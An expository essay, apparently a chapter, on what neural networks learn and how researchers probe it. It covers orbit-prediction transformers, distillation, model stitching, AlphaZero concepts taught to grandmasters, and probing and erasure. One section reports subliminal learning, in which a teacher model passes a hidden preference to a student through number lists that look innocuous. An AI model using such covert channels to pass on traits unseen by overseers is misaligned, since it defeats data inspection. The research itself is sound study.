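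Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed this in 2001, arguing that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to ride one. On their view, a skill is factual knowledge that the person who has it may not be able to put into words. Either way, a network's success at a task is evidence of know-how but doesn't show which facts, if any, the network has stored.

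An astronomer can know that the planets move in ellipses, and know how to compute their positions, without knowing why they move that way. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) summarises the philosopher Alison Hills's proposed list of the abilities that understanding why involves. A person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation and give it in their own words. They can work out the fact from the explanation and the explanation from the fact, and do the same for similar cases in which the facts are slightly different. So understanding why also requires know-how, namely knowing how to work with explanations.

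The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter has to spend part of each year in the underworld. That story is easy to vary, because it would work just as well with anger in place of grief, or another god in place of Demeter. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Its details are tied to one another and to independent facts, and it implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter.

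Kepler's first law states that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Taken alone, the law could have specified some other oval. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. Changing the exponent from 2 to 2.1 would make the ellipses turn slowly around the sun, contrary to what astronomers see. By Deutsch's criterion, Newton's theory is therefore the better explanation. However, the criterion has no agreed measure, and it applies to stated explanations, so a researcher has to extract an explanation from a network before applying it.

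### A model trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to do this for gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, wrote each one out as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it had not seen, so it could predict orbits, as Kepler did. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it had also learned the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them.

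They tested how the model learns something new from a little data. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about an orbit follows from its state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets, labelling points on orbits in each with a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the model on each dataset. If the model organised orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should have treated points with similar states similarly, but often they didn't.

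To extract a force law, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force between planet and sun in about 10,000 solar systems. They then gave its predictions to a program for symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula could use the two masses, m1 and m2, and the distance r. In the correct formula, the force is proportional to m1·m2/r². They ran the search on five samples of the model's predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m1)), and three didn't contain the distance. As a control, they gave the true state to a very simple method that copies answers from the most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of that method's predictions.

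Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on piecemeal heuristics and uses a different law for each sample. The first claim is more convincing than the second. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no short formula fits, so five unrelated formulas may only mean that the predictions were poor. Their results for the board game Othello give a better idea of what a model might learn instead. Models that nearly always predicted a legal move tended, when fine-tuned on new tasks, to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. They had learned enough about the board to continue the game, which was all their training required.

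The model in the orbit experiment may have contained information about the force before fine-tuning. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) to predict the force. On orbits outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, and found that fine-tuning had weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance.

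Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching the model the knowledge it is supposed to measure. This apparently happened with a simulation of a supernova. The original model predicted badly and a probe found almost nothing, but fine-tuning raised the correlation for the star's energy to 0.71.

This weakens the case against the orbit model but doesn't show that the model had found Newton's law. A planet's next position depends on its acceleration, so a good predictor will almost inevitably carry some information about the force. A network can also contain such information without using it, as the unused direction in network B showed. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe was 1/r² plus a remainder that still depended on the distance and the star's mass, and they acknowledge that this formula is only an approximation.

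The result also doesn't show that transformers can learn only ellipses. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a fault in how Vafa and colleagues had presented positions to the model. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated embeddings, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the model was given. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, which is all that Newton's laws require, they encoded the force better than the ellipse, and a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

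The model with the longer context also made better predictions, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accuracy alone can favour the account that explains less. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the Newtonian model would predict better in situations unlike the training data. They also note that even the Newtonian model doesn't output Newton's equations, and that they found the force only because they knew to look for it.

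### Giving understanding and having it

A scientist may use a network's predictions without understanding the world any better. Beisbart's example is weather forecasting. In 2021, a group built an ensemble of 32 networks with almost no meteorology built in, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading weather centre. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a storm. To understand from it why there will be a storm, people would need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and they would have to accept it with good reason and be able to reason with it. Beisbart argues that scientists usually can't gain this understanding, because they don't know whether the network contains an explanation and so can neither accept it nor use it.

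Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity in itself need not prevent us from understanding phenomena. Beisbart's position is closer to this than it looks, since Beisbart agrees that scientists can use a network in a longer investigation to infer facts that matter for an explanation. In that case, the people supply the explanation and the network is one of their instruments. The orbit studies fit this description fairly well, except that everyone involved already knew Newton's law.

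Beisbart sets aside whether a network has understanding of its own. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz address this question in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), where they describe three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and tracks how they change. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and learns a circuit that produces them all, as small networks trained on modular addition do. Beckmann and Queloz add that models often run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, which makes the models' understanding very unlike a person's.

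Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning is a relation between words and something outside language. That argument doesn't apply to the orbit model, which was trained on positions, though simulated ones. For this model, the dispute is over which abilities count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz's highest grade requires one mechanism behind many facts, and a circuit for fitting ellipses could qualify. Hills's list requires more, because fitting ellipses doesn't help answer questions about forces. On present evidence, the orbit model understands how planets move, in the weaker sense of understanding, but doesn't understand why they move that way, in the stronger sense.

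### Knowledge that a network writes out

Language models, by contrast, can write explanations down, and any of them can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of mid-2025 a list of a planet's positions, with the force at a few of them, and asked for the missing values. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and searches for a formula that fit them didn't recover the law. The test was small and the models are now old, but it shows that a model can be able to state a law and still not use it where it applies.

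Models now also write original mathematics. In "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Readers of those proofs don't have to trust the model, only the checker and the translation of the theorem into Lean. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are so recent that outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

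A proof of this kind is as symbolic as knowledge can be, and anyone can copy it, check it and build on it without looking inside the network. Having the proof doesn't make the weights that produced it any easier to read. A correct proof also need not be explanatory. Mathematicians have long distinguished proofs that show why a theorem holds from proofs that only establish that it does, and a proof checker accepts both kinds.

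## Passing on what a network knows without stating it

When a model writes out a proof, it puts a small part of what it learned into a form that anyone can copy. Most of what networks learn has no written form, but people can still pass it on. The receiver has to share something with the sender, and the methods differ mainly in how much the two must share.

### Copying weights

Copying the weights has the strictest requirements. The receiver must have the same layout as the original and needs all the weights, because each weight's effect depends on the others. For example, XOR networks A and B each give correct answers, but A's hidden layer joined to B's output unit produces 3 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. B's output unit adds the two hidden activations, whereas A's hidden layer needs an output unit that subtracts twice the second activation from the first.

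A full copy of a network's weights preserves everything the network learned, including its errors. To share only a later addition to a model, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the trained model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is a sum of r components, where r is the correction's rank. Each component measures the signal along one input direction and adds a proportional amount along one output direction. The corrections take up far less space than the model, but they are of little use without it.

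### Translating activations

Networks with different weights can't exchange halves directly, but one can sometimes continue from the other's activations if something translates them. For A and B, the translation can replace both of A's hidden activations with h1/2 − h2 and pass the result to B's output unit. The combined network gives the right output in all four rows of the table. When only one input is on, the translated activations are (0.5, 0.5), which B itself never produces. A's hidden layer doesn't record which input is on, so no translation could recover it, but B's output unit doesn't use that information.

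Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted translations of this kind between language models. They ran the same internet text through a smaller and a larger model from the same family, then fitted an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) to predict the activations at a layer of one model as closely as possible from those at a layer of the other. They fitted a second map for the opposite direction, and penalised the pair if converting activations to the other model's and back changed them.

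To test a map, they ran a text through the first part of one model, translated the activations and let the other model finish. They measured the average loss of the predictions, where lower is better. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 by itself and GPT-2 medium 2.77. Starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gave 3.08, about the same as the small model alone. With two Gemma 2 models, whose losses were 2.52 and 2.36, starting in the smaller and finishing in the larger gave 3.28, worse than either alone. Translating the smaller models' activations into the larger models' and back lost almost nothing.

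The maps can also transfer single features. A steering vector is a direction along which researchers push a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make a model answer in a particular language between the Gemma models. The translated vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more frequent languages. Vectors for following instructions about format transferred less well. Probes transferred better than steering vectors. On average over eight tasks, a probe trained on the smaller of two Pythia models was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

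Chen and colleagues also divided features into structural ones, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as one that responds to food. The structural features mostly transferred, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The team suggests that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which the smaller model would have no direction for.

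Researchers can fit such a map without knowing what any feature represents, but they need access to both models' activations. Each pair of models in this study came from one family and used the same tokens. The results are therefore good evidence that models of different sizes with the same training data organise much of what they learn in similar ways, but weaker evidence about models from different developers.

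### Learning from graded answers

Distillation trains one network, the student, to give the same outputs as another, the teacher. It requires no access to the teacher's internals, and the student can have a different architecture. Bucilă and colleagues had used much the same method in 2006, according to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), but the name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They pointed out that much of what a network has learned shows in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers.

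Suppose the teacher gives an image a probability of 0.95 of being a 2, 0.04 of being a 3 and 0.01 of being a 7. The label on the image is just "2", but the teacher's output also indicates that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7. The difference between 0.04 and 0.01 is so small, however, that it hardly affects the student's training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore divide the teacher's scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

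q_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_n/T))

Here z_i is the score for class i and q_i is its probability. With T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax function. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives (0.64, 0.22, 0.14) for these three probabilities at T = 3. This is equivalent to taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling the roots to sum to 1. The order of the classes stays the same, but the unlikely ones count for much more. The student trains at the same high temperature, often with the true labels as a second target, and then runs at T = 1.

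Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74.

They then removed every 3 from the images on which the student trained. The student still made only 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors occurred because the student had learned too low a bias for the output that stands for 3, which was never the right answer in training. When they raised this bias, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the new value using the test results, which inflates the figure a little, but one number can't encode the shape of a 3. The student must have learned the shape from the teacher's graded answers to other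 digits, such as a 2 or an 8 that looks slightly like a 3.

The student learned the teacher's behaviour without anyone showing it a 3 or describing one. It needed only the teacher's list of possible answers and some inputs on which the teacher's answers carried information about threes. It may not have learned the teacher's procedure, just as a student trained on A's answers could turn out to be B.

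### Favourite animals from lists of numbers

A student language model often trains on text that the teacher has written, without seeing the teacher's probabilities. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such a student can pick up a preference of the teacher's that the text doesn't mention. They instructed a language model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and trained a student on the rest, using a copy of the same model without the instruction. When they tested owls with GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers that named the owl as the student's favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%.

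The lists look random to a person, but the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the effect comes from the tokens at which teacher and student would choose differently. The effect disappears if the student's training skips those tokens.

The student can acquire skills in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was better than the original model at counting the letters in words wrote answers to general instructions. A student that started from the same original model trained on these answers and gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 instructions, stayed at the original level of about 27%. The gain was 32.5 points with a new teacher and training confined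 to the student's attention modules.

When the student came from a different model, training on the teacher's answers no longer taught it to count letters. Its accuracy was 9.8% before any training, 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, and 9.3% after training on the control answers. Direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a replication by other researchers, confirms that student models adopt traits from unrelated data, but finds that the effect's strength depends on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, showed no effect.

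Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. Students trained with LoRA corrections did so in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when all the weights were adjusted instead of using LoRA.

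The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. When the test left out this prompt, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, most of the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues switched off the corrections only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The students had apparently learned to favour the animal only in one setting. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass anything on. But subliminal learning isn't purely an artifact of LoRA, because a similar effect occurs in small image networks without LoRA.

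### Why the student needs the same starting weights

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the image version. A teacher network has ten outputs for the ten digits, plus some extra outputs that are ignored when it is trained to recognise digits. A student network starts from the same initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without any digits or labels. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, with three extra outputs, such a student reaches over 50% accuracy on digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

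Much smaller networks show how this is possible. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight w. The main output is 2 times the result, and the extra output is 3 times the result. Teacher and student both start with w = 1, so their main output is 2x and their extra output is 3x. Training the teacher on its main task changes its w to 2, which also changes its extra output to 6x. If the student then adjusts its own w to match the teacher's extra output, its w also becomes 2, and its main output becomes 4x, the same as the teacher's. The student can learn this from any inputs except 0.

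A student with a different starting point can match the extra output just as well and still learn the wrong main output. If its extra output is −3 times the hidden unit, it needs w = −2 to produce 6x, which makes its main output −4x.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for one small training step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, written as a list of numbers. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The argument, for a student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, runs as follows:

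1. Before its training, the student still has the starting weights. Its outputs therefore differ from the teacher's by approximately JΔ.
2. A small step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.
3. To see whether this step points the same way as Δ, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is proportional to the sum of the squares of the numbers in JΔ, which can't be negative.

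So the student never moves away from the teacher's weights in this step, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change was a small step that made it better at some task, then to a first approximation the student's step can't make the student worse at that task. The argument fails at the start if the two networks have different starting weights, because their outputs already differ for reasons other than the teacher's change.

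The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to acquire anything useful, so it is compatible with models that show no effect. It also covers only one training step, while real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the agreement in the image version throughout training. It was weak but consistently positive, and it contributed causally to what the student learned.

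Language models may acquire traits by a simpler mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that student models learn to add a steering vector, much as a researcher might by hand. In the paper's experiments, an image network that could learn only a fixed addition of this kind stayed near 10% accuracy on digits, so subliminal learning probably works differently in language models and image networks.

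In both versions, the numbers have their effect only on a model whose weights resemble the teacher's. A person who read all 10,000 lists could not detect the teacher's preference for wolves.

### AlphaZero and four grandmasters

People don't share weights or activations with a network, but they can study what it does. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, something that only a machine had learned. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

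Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation that the search preferred with continuations that it rated lower. If z⁺ stands for the activations at some point in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those at the same point in a worse one, they looked for a vector v with

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every point, where v·z is the weighted sum of the activations with the entries of v as weights. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, they wanted the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most entries 0. In practice, the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise win.

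For example, suppose a layer has two units and the margin is 1. After the first move, the activations in the preferred continuation exceed those in the worse one by (2, 1), and after the second move by (1, −0.5). The vector (1, 0) has dot products of 2 and 1 with these differences, so it meets both conditions, and no smaller vector does. Finding the smallest vector is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. The resulting vector marks something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives, but it has no name or description.

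Many such vectors are useless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For the first filter, they found other positions in which the same vector satisfied the conditions and used some of them to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually disagreed with the finished program about the best move in such positions. They trained this student to match the finished program's move probabilities, a form of distillation, and tested it on positions it had not trained on. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, so the study can't show whether some concepts are impossible to teach.

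To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues then kept a vector only if the main directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than the same number of directions from human games. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games took up 8,269 dimensions, while the same number of positions from grandmasters' games took up 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, although the number of dimensions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

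Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player. They solved about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved about four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
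| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain is still probably more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

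The larger problem is that the article describes no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for the same length of time, although the AI student had this control. Without it, nobody can tell whether the players learned the concepts or got used to the kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have started to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves, though they think players of this strength do so anyway. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty and describe the study as a proof of concept. The player who began with no correct answers gained the most, and some improvement from such a low score would be likely even without teaching.

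### What the grandmasters learned

The grandmasters can't have learned a rule, because nobody gave them one, and they didn't know which puzzles belonged to the same concept. Schut and colleagues later tried to describe one of the concepts. Their description amounts to using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This would fit many good plans, and they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

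The individual solutions are easier to explain. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The position is almost the same, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence of Black's king. Some moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. A grandmaster who follows this line learns why the detour works and could explain it to another player. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

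That explanation applies to one position, and the second round used new ones. To do better there, the players needed something that carried over. It could have been the concept that the vector represents, or a greater readiness to consider quiet moves and sacrifices that human principles advise against. The AI student's results give some support to the second possibility. Training on examples of one concept improved its results on random positions more than training on random positions did. So the student seems to have learned something about chess generally from the examples, as well as the particular concept.

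The grandmasters most likely gained some know-how in Ryle's sense, a better feeling for which moves deserve attention, along with explanations of the positions they studied. A concept in the stricter sense would also let them sort new cases, as the vector does by separating examples from non-examples. An experimenter could test this by showing the players pairs of unfamiliar positions and asking which one belongs with those they had studied. If their choices matched the vector's classification, they would have acquired AlphaZero's distinction, whether or not they could describe it. They could also give it a name, as researchers have tried to do with new words for language models.

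## What it takes to show that a network represents something

The vectors that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero separate chess positions that illustrate a concept from positions that don't. Such a vector proves that the activations differ between the two kinds of position, but AlphaZero might choose its moves without relying on the difference. The same doubt applies when researchers report that a language model knows nouns from verbs. The report can mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

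- A researcher can decode a word's category from the model's activations.
- The model uses this information to produce its output.
- The model represents the category, so it can also get the category wrong and act on the mistake.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives each of these claims a criterion and a test. She imagines that BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, is used to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This can be true only if something in BERT stands for parts of speech and, in this case, stands for the wrong one.

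Harding's first criterion, information, is that an observer can learn something about the property from the activations. This is a weak requirement. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but they don't represent it to the tree. Unlike a representation, information in this sense also can't be false, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes. Harding therefore adds two more criteria: the system must use the information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

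To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checks it on new examples. To test for use, the researcher reduces the information about the property while leaving all other information unchanged. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model that no longer has the information that a subject is singular should waver between "is" and "are". If it switches from "is" to "was", the intervention has probably damaged something else. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes an error the model made, changes the activations to fit the true label, and sees whether the output improves. If BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activations to represent a noun should make it more likely to accept the sentence. Nobody can check that all other information stays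 the same, so Harding treats these tests as ideals that real experiments approximate.

In XOR network B, the hidden activations h1 and h2 record which input is on, but the output is only their sum. If we replace both activations with their average, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5), which erases the information about which input is on, but the output is still 1. "Which input is on" therefore meets the information criterion but not the use criterion. "Exactly one input is on" meets both, since setting the sum of the activations to 0 changes the output.

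It is harder to say whether B represents "exactly one input is on". The rule counts an input as on if it is above one half, so for the inputs (0.6, 0.4) it gives 1, while B gives 0.2. B's hidden activations are (0.2, 0), and raising h1 to 1 corrects the output, so by Harding's test B misrepresented the input. But B computes the distance between its two inputs exactly, and 0.2 is the correct distance here.

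This is a small example of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state that is supposed to mean "dog" also occurs in response to foxes, a theory has to explain why it doesn't mean "dog or fox", which would make it correct in both cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must deal with this problem. One influential answer is that content depends on function, which comes from evolution or a history of successful use. Harding instead stipulates the task, so 0.2 is an error if B's task is XOR but not if its task is to measure distance.

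*Representation in large language models* (2025) has almost the same information condition and a related condition on use, but it drops misrepresentation from the list and objects to making representation relative to a task. The objection is partly convincing, because a general account shouldn't depend on which task an experimenter has in mind. But a network's errors are still useful evidence, because rival descriptions of what it represents, such as "exactly one" and "distance", often agree on the cases it gets right.

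### Probes and what they can learn for themselves

Most probes are linear. For a word with activations h, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(A·h + b)

where p lists the probability of each label. The table A has one row of weights for each label, and b has one constant for each. Training adjusts A and b on labelled words and leaves the language model alone. Barez and colleagues date the height of this research to between 2016 and 2019, when probes produced a long catalogue of properties that activations contain.

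The worry is that a probe may learn the task itself. If the activations identify the word "walk", a probe can simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. A word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the figures, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

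| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and much more capacity to memorise. With the hidden layer, the probe also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.". Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself, so the distinction may have come from the probe rather than from ELMo.

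Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, 26.0 on the first, and 20.6 on a network with ELMo's word embeddings and untrained weights. The probe apparently relied less on recognising individual words on the second layer. Its accuracy was 96.6% on that layer, slightly less than on the first, and 96.3% on the untrained network. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

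The control task has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives each word a single fixed tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that ranked as the most selective on other tests. On the control task it appeared the least selective, because it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. That assumption is wrong, because a word's identity is enough to look up its tag.

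Selectivity is still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but some current work needs other controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds directions without fitting a classifier, by subtracting the average activations for examples without a property from the average for examples with it. Such a direction has little capacity to memorise, but it could still separate new examples by chance. The paper therefore compares it with directions from randomised labels and with random directions, and accounts for the spread of the control scores. If random directions average 0.5 but often reach 0.7, a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that the direction tracks the property.

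Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the network doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from the trained network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With a training set of the same size and mixed tenses, accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, in networks trained on the full data, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The past-tense experiment shows that the training task didn't need tense, but showing that the network doesn't use it would take an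 intervention.

When a probe succeeds on new examples and clearly beats its controls, the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can read. If it fails, another kind of probe might still succeed. For example, no linear probe can compute XOR from the two inputs, even though they determine the answer.

### Patching and erasure

To patch a network, a researcher runs it on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the second run finish. If the output changes, the output depends on something that differs between the copied activations and the ones they replaced.

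The effect of an intervention may not depend on the difference that the researcher had in mind. Suppose we want to test whether B uses information about which input is on, so we run it on (1, 0) and copy in h1 from its run on (0, 1). The hidden activations change from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the output falls from 1 to 0 because the patch has changed the sum h1 + h2, which B uses. This doesn't show that B uses information about which input is on. Exactly one input is on in both runs, so exchanging only that information should leave the output at 1. Copying both activations produces (0, 1), and the output stays at 1. This is why Harding asks for interventions that leave other information unchanged and for effects of the expected kind.

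Erasure removes information without putting anything in its place. If u is a direction of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

It measures how far the activations lie along u and subtracts that much of u. For B and the direction (0.71, −0.71), this gives the averaging described above. In a language model, erasing one direction is seldom enough. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property, erase the directions it uses, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and count how many words it still predicts correctly. As a baseline, they erase the same number of random directions.

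They tested BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The table gives their results for the last layer when the input included the word BERT had to predict. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions erased | Words correct, intact | After random erasure | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
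| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Erasing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while random erasure lowered it by fewer than five. The gap was similar when the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training. Accuracy then fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random erasure. When Elazar and colleagues added the correct part of speech back and retrained the final stage, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing information caused most of the drop. This is good evidence that BERT uses something closely tied to part of speech.

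A probe can also find phrase boundaries in the last layer, but erasing them there did not reduce accuracy. BERT may have used them earlier, because erasing them from the middle layers did reduce accuracy when the word was hidden. A probe can thus decode a label that is left over from a step the network has already completed. The figures for grammatical relations are much weaker evidence, because erasing those relations removed 738 of 768 dimensions. Almost any model would fail after losing that many, and BERT failed even when the directions removed were random.

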